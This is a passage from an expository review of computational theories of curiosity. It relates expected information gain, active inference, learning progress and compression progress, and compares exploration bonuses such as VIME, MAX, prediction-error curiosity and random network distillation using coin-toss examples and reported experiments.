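When the agent has preferences, it again has to trade off learning against getting the outcome it likes. Suppose the agent likes heads, and there is a third coin, C, which it knows has heads on both sides. If c is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, G is 0.498 for a toss of A and 0.737 for a toss of C, so the agent chooses the lower G, tosses A and learns something. If c is 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, G is 0.791 for A and 0.322 for C, so the agent tosses C and is certain to get heads.

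Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compared two ways an agent can pursue a preferred distribution of outcomes. The first is to make its outcomes as desirable as possible on average, which is ordinary reward maximisation and contains no separate term for information. The second is to make the distribution of outcomes it predicts match the distribution it prefers. The divergence between these two distributions contains an information-gain term with a minus sign, so an agent that minimises the divergence has a reason to seek information.

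The information term therefore depends on the choice of objective, and minimising the divergence alone does not lead to the active-learning criterion. With no preferences, an agent that does this will maximise H(y), the entropy of the outcome. This is uncertainty sampling, which gives coins A and B the same score. Expected free energy separates them because it also includes the ambiguity, which is 0.469 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

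### The curiosity coefficient

Some versions of active inference give information an adjustable weight. In *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), the agent scores each possible query as β × EIG minus an estimate of how far the query's outcome will fall short of the best one. The paper calls β the curiosity coefficient. A companion paper, *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), describes it as the exchange rate between knowledge and goals.

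Li and colleagues proved two theorems about this agent, and both require "sufficient curiosity". At every step, β must be large enough that β × EIG is at least as large as the expected cost for at least one available query. The agent picks the query with the highest score, so its choice also meets this condition.

The first theorem is that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth. It assumes a discrete set of hypotheses, a prior with finite entropy H₀, and false hypotheses that predict higher costs than the true one by an average margin of at least A. The agent can't expect to gain more than H₀ bits in total, and its expected cost per bit never exceeds β, so its total expected cost is at most βH₀. Any probability it gives to false hypotheses adds to its expected cost at a rate of at least A, so the limit on cost also limits how long false beliefs can last. At most βH₀ / (Aε) steps are needed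 to bring the expected probability of the false hypotheses down to ε. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a β of 2 and a margin of 0.5, it takes at most 240 steps to reach 5%.

The second theorem concerns regret, the total shortfall of the agent's outcomes from the best possible. It applies when the agent is optimising an unknown function that it models with a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth functions. The bound on regret includes a term for errors in the agent's cost estimates. If those errors don't shrink, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and gives only a weak guarantee.

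The first theorem describes how curiosity helps an agent that also has a task. It offers no guarantee for an agent that cares only about information, which is the one case where active inference and active learning coincide. For that agent, every outcome has zero cost, so the predicted cost is the same under every hypothesis. The margin A is then zero, and the formula gives no finite number of steps.

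A fixed amount of curiosity may not be enough for an agent that has to learn where its actions lead while earning as much reward as it can, according to Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*. After N tries of an action, the information to be gained from another try shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the typical error in the action's estimated value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After a hundred tries, the first has fallen to a hundredth and the second only to a tenth. A bonus for information therefore soon becomes too small to correct an unlucky early estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that, on some problems, an agent that gives information a fixed weight and always takes the highest-scoring action has a constant chance of abandoning the best action for good, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

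Replacing the information gain with its suitably scaled square root solves this problem, and regret then grows only with the square root of time. The two papers make different assumptions but are compatible. Li and colleagues require their condition to hold at every step, and a β that is large enough at first may be too small once information is scarce.

### Planning and travelling

An agent may use the active-learning formula to plan several steps ahead, whereas most of the active learners described so far choose one observation at a time. Suppose a drawer holds more coins like A, each with its own unknown bias, and unlocking it takes a turn and gives no information. A learner that looks only one step ahead will never unlock the drawer, because another toss of A is always expected to yield a little information. With three turns, tossing A three times yields 0.862 bits on average, while unlocking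 the drawer and tossing two new coins yields 1.062.

A learner can see this only by planning, and planning is possible because expected information gains add up. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action as

q = EIG + Σ p(y) v(y)

where v(y) is the most information the agent can expect to gain in its remaining steps if it observes y. They call q the "curiosity Q-value" and prove that an agent which always takes the action with the highest q gains the most information it can expect over a fixed lifetime. The calculation is rarely practical. With four actions and two possible outcomes, looking ten steps ahead means considering over a billion sequences.

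The length of the agent's lifetime also matters. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected information from T tosses grows without limit as T increases, so an agent that lives forever can't rank its plans by their total information. The usual remedy is to discount later gains. Discounting can change which plan is best even when the totals are finite, as Viteri and colleagues show with a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or play with a flashing display. Under their prior, both plans eventually yield 2 bits, because if the alarm never rings, an agent that plays will slowly become convinced that it won't. The agent is therefore indifferent without discounting, but any discounting makes it prefer to find out at once. However, they prove that if there are only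 finitely many possible worlds and the agent's prior rules none of them out, an agent that maximises total information will choose a plan whose evidence is at least as good as every other plan's, whenever such a plan exists.

Planning matters most when an agent has to travel. An active learner that classifies web pages can ask about any page, but a robot that maps air pollution has to drive to each place and can take readings on the way, so it should choose between paths rather than points. Lopes and Montesano discuss an example similar to the robot.

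Little and Sommer measured how much this constraint slows learning. They compared an agent that could jump to any state at each step with one that had to move there by its own actions. Both chose the option they expected to give the most information immediately. In worlds where each action could lead almost anywhere, the difference was negligible. In mazes of 36 rooms, with hidden transporters that dropped the agent in a trap, the agent that had to travel fell far behind and did no better than one that moved at random. An agent that planned its route learned faster. A statistician could plan in the same way, so the difference is in the problems the two fields usually study, not in the formula.

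### Who chooses the unknown?

In active learning, someone has usually decided what the learner should find out, such as which pages a user likes or what disease a patient has. Lopes and Montesano reserve "curiosity" for cases where the agent has to discover or create its own goals. They compare this to childhood, when an animal can learn for the sake of learning and use the skills later.

Someone has to specify the unknown, h, before the formula gives a value. A designer who rewards a robot for information about the layout of a building has chosen h, just as a statistician would, even if the robot may choose its own route and perhaps its own intermediate goals.

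An agent whose goals will change has a reason to collect information beyond what its current goal requires. Kandemir and Çelikok compared their square-root version of information gain with a leading method that explores only to estimate the value of actions under the current goal. Information gain had the weaker guarantee when the goal was fixed. But when an adversary chose each new goal after seeing the agent's data, the goal-specific method could fail almost completely, while the information-seeking agent's regret still grew only with the square root of time. They point out that an agent that sets its own goals from its experience may be in a similar position.

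### Lasting facts and passing states

The formula is the same whether the unknown, h, is a lasting feature of the world or a temporary state. The bias of coin A is a lasting feature, which statisticians call a parameter. The identity of the toy in the blue box today is a temporary state, and if someone changes the toy each night, yesterday's answer is useless.

In Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, "active learning" means only the search for information about parameters. They call the search for information about hidden states "active inference", which is also the name of the theory as a whole. A reader used to the ordinary meaning of active learning may easily misread them, since a doctor who orders a test to find out what is wrong with a patient is an active learner in the ordinary sense but not in theirs.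 (They also use "novelty" for the information to be gained about parameters, and not for how rarely the agent has met something.)

Their simulations show why they draw the distinction. A rat in a maze can go to a safe arm, which always holds one food pellet, or a risky arm, which sometimes holds four. In the first task, the chance of finding food in the risky arm is fixed, but the rat doesn't know it. A rat that seeks information about parameters tries the risky arm and soon learns whether it is worthwhile. A rat that seeks information only about hidden states never tries the risky arm, because it has no hidden state to discover and avoids ambiguous outcomes.

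In the second task, the odds in the risky arm change at random from trial to trial, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals the current odds. The rat that seeks information about states checks the cue on every trial and does best. The rat that seeks information about parameters learns nothing on one trial that helps it on the next. When the odds stay the same and the cue is available, both rats do well.

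The choice of unknown also affects whether the reward ever runs out. An agent can learn only a limited amount about a parameter with a few possible values, whereas a state that keeps changing supplies new uncertainty every time. If the girl wants to know which animal the green box will show next, she can gain 1 bit each time she lifts the lid, however many times she has already done so. Kandemir and Çelikok found the same weakness in expected free energy. When an agent can observe states directly, the term for information about states equals the entropy of the state it predicts, which never disappears in a world with any randomness. They proved that this term can keep an agent from the best action indefinitely, even if the agent has been told exactly how the world works and where the rewards are.

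Some models therefore include only one kind of information. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (2026) models movement towards light as curiosity-driven exploration. It rewards the agent for gaining information about its hidden alignment with the light source, but leaves out information about parameters because they stay fixed while the agent moves.

### Function, mechanism and identity

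Researchers use the shared formula to support three claims about curiosity. The first is that curiosity exists because it leads animals to gain information. The second is that a brain or a machine calculates something like expected information gain and acts on the result. The third, and strongest, is that being curious is nothing more than seeking to maximise this quantity.

Oaksford and Chater's work on hypothesis testing (1994) is closest to the claim about function. They argued that people's choices of evidence make sense as attempts to gain information, but this doesn't explain how people arrive at those choices. Lopes and Montesano cite Gottlieb and colleagues (2013) for the view that curiosity is an intrinsic drive in most animals, and justify such a drive on the grounds that it is useful for many later problems. Little and Sommer tested this idea in simulation and found that agents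 that learned more efficiently while exploring were later better at reaching a range of goals. The equivalence shows that an animal rewarded for changes in its beliefs would tend to choose informative actions. But an animal could also gain a lot of information by following a cruder rule, such as approaching anything unfamiliar.

An engineer can program the formula into a machine, so it can be true by design that the machine uses it. Claiming that animals use it requires evidence that it predicts their behaviour better than competing formulas do. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predict that the value of information adds to the value of a reward, so an animal will sometimes give up food to learn something it can't use. Pigeons and starlings do accept worse odds or smaller rewards to find out early what they will get.

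But simple addition also implies that the size of the reward shouldn't affect how much an animal wants the news. In an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues (2015), monkeys wanted it more when more water was at stake. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this result by assuming that larger offers also make the animal's choices less random. That assumption may be true, but they added it after seeing the data, so the match is weak support for the original prediction. One of the journal's referees called their work "an engineering paper" and complained that it made no falsifiable predictions. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had added a section on predictions in response to the first round of reviews, and the other referee was largely satisfied.

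The claim that curiosity is information gain is often a matter of wording. Sun and colleagues call a sum of expected information gains a "curiosity Q-value". Li and colleagues write that "curiosity is knowledge", though what they prove is that an agent with a large enough β will learn the truth under certain conditions. Friston and colleagues (2017) went further and offered a formal account of curiosity itself in terms of active inference. The equivalence shows only that two calculations have the same average, and they give different results for a single coin toss, so it can't establish that curiosity is information gain. It also doesn't distinguish a curious person from a program that picks web pages for a user to label, since both could be maximising the same quantity.

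## Is learning progress the same as information gain?

Some researchers think that curiosity is a drive for learning progress, the rate at which a learner's predictions or performance improve. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, a study of whether expected effort affects curiosity, traces the idea to artificial intelligence and robotics. Whether learning progress is the same as information gain depends on how one measures progress. If progress is a fall in uncertainty about some unknown, its expected value is the expected information gain. Roboticists usually measure a fall in prediction error instead, which is a different quantity.

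### Rewarding improvement instead of error

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its predictions failed. He expected the agent to seek out whatever it predicted badly, learn to predict it, and then lose interest. But if the world is partly random, the agent can never learn to predict the random parts, so it will keep collecting rewards there. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) therefore rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead, and defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment".

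His system has a controller that selects actions by Q-learning and two modules that learn to make predictions. One module predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The other estimates how large the first module's errors tend to be in each situation. Both adjust after every observation, and the agent's reward is the resulting drop in the second module's error estimate. If the estimate rises, the reward is negative. In a random part of the world, the estimate soon settles at a high level and the reward disappears.

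Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others were predictable. The system concentrated on the states where it could still improve, so its error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of a system that explored at random.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, uses two extreme cases to illustrate the problem. An agent that stays in the dark can soon predict everything it sees. An agent in front of a screen of white noise can never predict the next image, and by the usual measure each image is very surprising. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will watch the screen forever, while one rewarded for correct predictions will stay in the dark. An agent rewarded for progress will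 do neither for long, because its errors are not falling in either place.

Schmidhuber later used the dark room to criticise Friston's theory, arguing that agents that minimise free energy would prefer highly predictable places. The expected free energy described earlier partly avoids this problem because it includes a term for information. An agent without a strong preference for darkness would leave the room if there were something to learn outside.

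Expected information gain also handles both cases. The noisy screen is like coin B when the learner knows it is fair, and the dark room is like a coin the learner knows has two heads. Tossing either coin teaches the learner nothing. But the learner must already know that the screen is random and the room is predictable, or at least have hypotheses that allow for this. A progress-seeking agent can start without a concept of noise and give up on the screen after its predictions fail to improve.

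The agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, imagines a world with boxes of two colours. Every box of one colour contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every box of the other contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open new boxes of the first colour, so it can expect progress from a box before it looks inside.

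### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's later papers describe progress in terms of data compression. A program that predicts data well can also store it in fewer bits, by giving short codes to likely events. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, can be used to compress records of many different falling objects. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes that an agent should store everything it observes, keep looking for shorter ways to encode it, and be rewarded in proportion to the number of bits it saves. He calls data interesting to an observer while the observer is still learning to compress them.

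On this view, someone choosing a song should pick one with a pattern they are about to learn, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one so unfamiliar that it sounds arbitrary. Schmidhuber extends the idea to art, science and jokes, but his evidence that it describes people is mostly examples like this.

In his 2010 paper, Schmidhuber has the agent test its old and new models on the same data, which is its whole history so far. Suppose a learner tosses coin A and sees a head. Its old model gave that head a probability of 0.5, so storing the result took 1 bit. Its updated model gives a head a probability of 0.82, which takes only 0.286 bits, so it has saved 0.714 bits. This figure overstates what the learner has gained, because the test uses the toss it has just learned from. A model that memorised its history would do even better. He therefore also counts the bits needed to describe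 the model.

Compression progress also differs from information gain because an agent can make it without observing anything new. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate them all. An agent that had stored a million digits and then worked out the rule would save many bits and earn a large reward. Its information gain would be zero, because information gain is defined for a learner that has already drawn every conclusion its data support. Similarly, a mathematician who understands a proof after studying it for an hour has made progress in Schmidhuber's sense.

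### A robot that follows its progress

Testing a model on its entire history soon becomes impractical, so working systems use recent errors instead. But if a robot stops trying to grip objects, which it predicts badly, and looks at a blank wall, its errors will fall even though it has learned nothing. A robot that only compares its latest errors with earlier ones will therefore earn rewards by switching between hard and easy activities.

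Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, solved this by having the robot compare errors only within the same kind of activity. The robot finds these kinds itself. It records each experience as a situation, an action and the sensor readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, the robot splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. It might split a region at a certain speed of one wheel, for example.

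Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the experiences in that region, and its own list of squared prediction errors. To measure progress, the robot averages roughly the last 25 errors on the list and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier:

progress = ē(t − 15) − ē(t)

where ē is the average error and t counts the experiences in that region. Before acting, the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region to which each belongs, and chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random instead, which keeps adding experiences to the regions it would otherwise neglect.

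They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds and shared a room with a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy move at random, so the robot could not predict the distance. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in a third range made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the speeds of the robot's wheels. Starting with no information about these effects, the robot tried everything for about 250 steps and then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump. Once it could predict the distance well for those sounds, it moved on to the sounds that made the toy stop. It rarely made the sounds that led to random movement.

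They compared this robot with one that chose its actions at random, and repeated the comparison 100 times. The curious robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster and ended with a smaller error. Early on, the random robot was ahead because the curious one was still spending its time on the easy sounds. They also report that their method was faster than "traditional active learning methods", but the only one they compared it with chose the action with the largest expected error. That method is close to uncertainty sampling, and both tend to choose noisy actions, so the experiment does not show that learning progress is a better guide than expected information gain.

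*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) extends the idea to people and animals as the learning-progress hypothesis, which holds that the brain finds it rewarding when its predictions improve. An infant should be more interested in predicting how her hand will move than in predicting whether a wall will move, which is too easy, or what colour the next passing car will be, which she cannot learn to predict. She would then tend to choose activities of intermediate difficulty without having to measure difficulty. When one activity stops yielding progress, she would move to another, perhaps one that her new skills have made easier to learn.

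### The formal relation

Researchers relate learning progress and information gain in different ways. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper calls information gain, the divergence of posterior from prior, "essentially another measure of learning progress". *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* lists the two as separate factors that might underlie curiosity. The 2016 statement of the hypothesis describes activities where predictions are improving as ones where uncertainty is decreasing, as if these were the same.

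Learning progress is the same as information gain if progress means a reduction in uncertainty about the unknown, h. Observing y then reduces that uncertainty by H(h) − H(h | y), and the average reduction over the possible outcomes is, by definition, the expected information gain.

To compare information gain with prediction error, we need a way to score predictions. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, −log₂ p(y), which is the same formula as for surprise. If the learner's model is correct, its average loss is the entropy of the outcome it predicts, and rearranging the earlier formula gives

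average loss = EIG + Σ p(h) H(y | h)

The last term is the irreducible uncertainty, which is 0.469 bits for every toss of A. When the average loss changes from one toss to the next, the change must therefore come from the expected information gain. If L(n) is the average loss on toss n, then

L(n) − L(n + 1) = EIG(n) − EIG(n + 1)

so average progress is equal to the drop in expected information gain.

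| Coin A, averaged over earlier tosses | First toss | Second toss | Third toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the bias before the toss | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.258 bits |
| Average prediction loss | 1.000 bits | 0.680 bits | 0.589 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 0.120 bits |
| Progress since the previous toss | – | 0.320 bits | 0.091 bits |

The expected information gain of 0.531 bits is also the amount by which the learner's average loss on the first toss exceeds that of someone who knows the bias. Expected information gain therefore measures how much the learner's predictions could still improve, while progress measures how fast that amount is shrinking. If the learner keeps tossing, its average loss will approach 0.469 bits, so its progress will add up to 0.531 bits, but its information gains will add up to the 1 bit of uncertainty it had about the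 bias.

The progress figures, 0.320 and 0.091, are also the expected information that the first two tosses of A provide about the next toss, which Bickford Smith and colleagues call EPIG. If the learner uses squared error instead, as the robot did, its average progress is 0.102 after the first toss and 0.022 after the second. These are the expected reductions in the variance of the bias, the criterion that Cohn and his colleagues used. So when a learner with a correct model repeatedly observes one source, the fall in its prediction error matches one of these two active-learning criteria, depending on how it scores its errors.

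Information gain and progress can also lead to different choices. Suppose a learner has tossed A once and can either toss it again or try a new coin, whose bias is 0.78 or 0.22 with equal probability. A toss of the new coin is expected to give 0.240 bits of information about that coin's bias, compared with 0.211 bits about A's bias from another toss of A, so a learner seeking information will try the new coin. But tossing the new coin is expected to reduce the loss on that coin by only 0.072 bits, while tossing A again is expected to reduce the loss on A by 0.091 bits, so a learner seeking the fastest progress will toss A again.

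The equation holds only if the model is correct, the loss is logarithmic and the learner repeatedly observes the same source. If the learner moves from A to B, for example, its loss may change simply because B has a different amount of irreducible uncertainty. The robot's regions were meant to solve this problem.

### Probabilities and records of errors

To calculate expected information gain, a learner needs a prior over hypotheses and the probability of each outcome under each hypothesis. Oudeyer and colleagues thought this unrealistic for robots. Methods from experimental design usually assumed independent, normally distributed errors, but a robot in an ordinary room meets many kinds of noise at once. They also knew of no efficient way to apply those methods to continuous movements and sensor readings.

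A robot that measures progress needs only its predictions and a record of how wrong they were. The predictor can be a neural network, a table of past cases or anything else that learns, and it doesn't have to output a confidence estimate. In the experiment with the toy, each region's predictor found the most similar past experience and predicted the same result.

The disadvantage is that a record of errors takes time to build up, and individual errors are a poor guide to progress. The learner's loss on the first toss of A is always 1 bit. On the second, it is 0.286 bits if the coin lands the same way again and 2.474 bits if it does not. The measured progress is therefore either 0.714 or −1.474 bits, and neither is close to the average of 0.320, so the robot averages many errors. It also has to assume that it will keep improving in a region where it has recently improved. A learner with a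 prior can calculate the value of a coin before the first toss.

Schmidhuber disagreed with Oudeyer and colleagues about how best to measure progress. One of his early methods compared a predictor just before and just after a single experience, and Oudeyer and colleagues objected that this makes the measure sensitive to chance. In his 2010 paper, Schmidhuber replied that the small changes caused by random inputs cancel out over time, and that testing both versions of the predictor on the whole history avoids the problem. He also objected that their robot looks only one step ahead, so it will choose a little progress now over a lot later. Oudeyer and colleagues had simplified the robot this way to study the measure of progress without the complications of planning.

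### Wrong models and changing worlds

Information gain and progress can move in opposite directions when the learner's model is wrong. Suppose A is fair, but the learner still thinks its bias must be 0.9 or 0.1. Whichever way the first toss lands, the learner will favour one bias by 9 to 1, and its realised information gain will be 0.531 bits, exactly as it expected. But it will now predict the second toss with too much confidence, and its average loss on that toss will rise from 1 bit to 1.380 bits. It expected an average progress of 0.320 bits and got −0.380. An agent that follows expected information gain will still expect to gain 0.211 bits from another toss, but an agent that records its errors will have evidence that something is wrong.

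However, the record does not show what the mistake is, and sometimes it does not show that there is one. If B has two heads and the learner is certain it is fair, the learner's loss will be 1 bit on every toss, so it will make no progress, just as it expects no information. A simpler program that predicted each toss from the proportion of heads so far would improve quickly. A lack of progress may therefore mean that there is nothing to learn, or only that this learner can't learn what there is. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs into a wall and bounces off. The bounce follows the laws of physics, but the robot lacks the detailed knowledge of its body and the wall needed to predict it, so the bounce is effectively random for that robot.

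A change in the world has a similar effect. Suppose the learner has seen three heads from A, and someone then replaces A with a coin that lands tails nine times in ten. The learner gives odds of 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads, so it expects only 0.003 bits from another toss. If it tosses the coin anyway, its average loss will be about 2.99 bits, up from 0.47. It will then make rapid progress as further tosses correct its beliefs. In the robot's system, though, the initial jump in error counts as negative progress and drives the robot away, so it may need some random actions before it discovers that there is something new to learn. (Researchers disagree about whether a rise in error should count against an activity, and Schmidhuber's 1991 paper also describes a reward based on the absolute size of the change in the model's predictions.)

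A Bayesian learner can allow for such changes by including a small chance that someone swaps the coin between tosses. Its uncertainty then grows while it isn't looking, and so does the information it expects from another toss, so it has a reason to check the coin again from time to time. The robot has no such reason to return to a region, because its record of errors there doesn't change while it is elsewhere. But the Bayesian learner has to anticipate the kind of change that might happen, which the robot doesn't need to do.

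### Combining the measures

*Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration* (Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) contrasts traditional theories, which treat curiosity as a desire to know, with newer ones, which treat it as a drive to learn. The review models how uncertainty, information gain and learning progress change as someone explores. It identifies limitations in past theories and proposes a single account that combines their strengths, in which curiosity is a tool for exploring an environment as well as possible. It also describes curiosity as a "common currency" for exploration, which a person or animal has to balance against other drives, such as hunger and safety.

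Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), responding to the review, say it promotes learning progress as a key mechanism for optimal exploration. That is compatible with an account that includes several quantities, but the predictions depend on how much each one contributes. For coin A, all three quantities fall from toss to toss, so watching someone gradually lose interest in the coin would not show which one the person was following. The choice between A and the new coin is a better test, because information gain and learning progress favour different coins.

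There is also a practical reason to combine them. A learner that encounters something new has no record of errors for it, so it can only estimate from its prior how much there is to learn. If its errors later don't fall as the estimate implied, it has reason to doubt the estimate. The learner could therefore use expected information gain to decide what to try first, and its actual progress to decide whether to continue.

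## How well do machines explore when rewarded for information?

A program can calculate the information from a coin toss exactly because it can list both possible biases. An agent that uses a neural network to predict its surroundings can't list its hypotheses, which are settings of the network's weights, because there may be millions of weights and each can take any value. To find its exact posterior after a single observation, the agent would have to average the probability of that observation over every possible setting. It could instead count how often it has tried each action in each state, which is a cruder guide to what it doesn't yet know, but this soon becomes impossible too. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action take 26 numbers to describe. Even after rounding each number to one of ten values, the agent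 would need a table with 10²⁶ entries.

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers proposed several substitutes that a program can calculate. Some approximate information gain, while others replace it with something simpler.

### Approximating the posterior

VIME stands for variational information maximizing exploration. "Variational" means that it replaces a distribution too complicated to calculate with the closest one of a simpler kind. VIME gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, so the agent's beliefs consist of a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. After each action, the program estimates how the latest observation would change these numbers. The agent's reward is the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. For example, if one weight's mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.8, that weight contributes 0.24 bits to the reward.

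This reward has the form of realised information gain, but it does not use the exact posterior and ignores any relationships between the weights. The agent receives the reward only after acting, so it relies on ordinary reinforcement learning to discover which actions tend to change its beliefs. Houthooft and colleagues also divide each reward by the typical size of recent rewards, so the scaled reward shows whether an experience was more informative than usual, not how much the agent still has to learn.

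"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" tested agents rewarded for information gain on tasks that give no other reward until the agent succeeds, such as driving a car out of a valley or making a simulated cheetah run forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Agents rewarded for their network's prediction errors also did badly, while those using VIME reached the goal in most cases. When the bonus for information gain was too large, the agent explored at the expense of the task.

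Houthooft and colleagues also found a link to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the approximate posterior were exact, the bits an agent saved by updating its model would equal the divergence of its prior from its posterior, which is information gain with the two distributions swapped. After the first head from coin A, for example, the information gain is 0.531 bits and the reversed divergence is 0.737 bits. The two measures are almost equal when beliefs change only slightly, and the choice between them made no significant difference in the experiments.

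### Disagreement between models

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, trained several networks on different parts of the agent's experience and treated them as a sample from the agent's posterior. Their method, MAX, scores an action by how much the networks' predictions of its outcome differ, using the same calculation as BALD. The score therefore keeps both terms of the formula, so randomness in the outcome does not by itself raise it.

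MAX uses a small ensemble of networks instead of the full posterior. The networks may agree because they all make the same mistake, and an ensemble of eight cannot produce a score above 3 bits. When states vary continuously, Shyam and colleagues also replace Shannon's entropy with a related measure that is easier to calculate, so the score is then related to information gain but not equal to it.

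MAX can score an action before the agent takes it, so the agent can plan a route to the places where its models' predictions differ. In one test, the agent moved left or right along a chain of 50 states, with the effects of its two actions swapped in about half of them. MAX tried every move within about 15 episodes, while two methods that reward new experiences only after the agent finds them had tried about 40% after 60 episodes. When one end of the chain became a trap with random outcomes, MAX slowed down but still explored the rest.

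In a U-shaped maze, MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, while the agents that did not plan got only about halfway in that time. One of those agents used the same disagreement score as MAX, which suggests that planning was responsible for much of the difference. An agent rewarded for prediction errors did poorly because the robot's movements were slightly noisy.

MAX's planning is flawed because it adds up the scores of future actions without allowing for what the agent will learn along the way. It would value two tosses of coin A at 0.531 bits each, or 1.062 bits in total, although together they yield only 0.742 bits. In the chain, this led the agent to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones. MAX also takes more computation than the methods it beat.

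### Prediction errors

An agent can calculate its prediction error without keeping a distribution over hypotheses. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded an agent in proportion to the squared error in its prediction of what would happen next. Like uncertainty sampling, this reward keeps the learner's overall uncertainty about the outcome but drops the term that subtracts irreducible uncertainty.

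Pathak and colleagues tried to make up for the missing term by changing what the agent has to predict. An agent that predicts every pixel will keep being rewarded for watching leaves move in a breeze, because it can never predict them well. They trained a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help identify the action, so training gives the network no incentive to represent them. The agent then predicts the network's summary of the next image instead of its pixels.

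Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game with nine rooms, where the agent had to find a vest at least 270 steps away. With white noise covering 40% of the image, the agent achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. Without the noise, the agent scored 100%, compared with 46.1% for VIME. But the VIME result came from another paper, which had paired VIME with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that prediction error is a better reward than information gain.

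Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept prediction error as the reward but removed the randomness from the prediction target. They set one network's weights at random and never changed them. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar images and to shrink as the agent sees more images like them.

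The target is a random network's output, which has no irreducible uncertainty, so the method doesn't need to subtract any. But the target also leaves out what the agent needs to learn, because the agent can predict the network's output without predicting what its own actions will do. The reward is therefore closer to novelty than to information gain. Suppose the agent has seen many coins land heads and tails, and then receives coin A, which looks like all the others. Both outcomes would look familiar, so the agent would get almost no reward for the toss, although the information gain is 0.531 bits.

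### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's white-noise screen became known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a working version in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, after training agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. In 75% of 48 Atari video games, an agent that used Pathak's features outscored one that acted at random. One reason may be that losing a life sends the player back to the familiar start of the game, so an agent that seeks prediction errors has a reason to stay alive.

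Burda and colleagues then used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with a bonus for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television, and an action that switched it to a random channel, slowed learning drastically. Some agents eventually reached the reward consistently, but only after much longer training. Pathak's features, which had filtered out noise that the agent couldn't affect, gave less protection here, presumably because the agent's own action changed the picture.

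The television keeps attracting the agent because learning cannot reduce the part of the agent's average surprise that comes from randomness. If the television has eight equally likely channels, an agent that already knows this still gets 3 bits of surprise every time it changes the channel.

The same problem can arise without adding a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with one for errors in predicting the next screen. Their Atari games sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which players explore a maze of rooms to find keys and treasure, the agent rewarded for errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Because of the random repeats, it could not predict whether one more step near the doorway would take it through, so its error never went away.

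| Average final score | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | Error in predicting the random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

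In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent did worse with the bonus for errors than with no bonus, but with the random-network bonus it beat the average human score. Even with that bonus, it scored far below people in three of the other games. It also seldom saved keys for the last two doors of the first level, because opening earlier doors brought an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus works for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for exploration that depends on a long plan.

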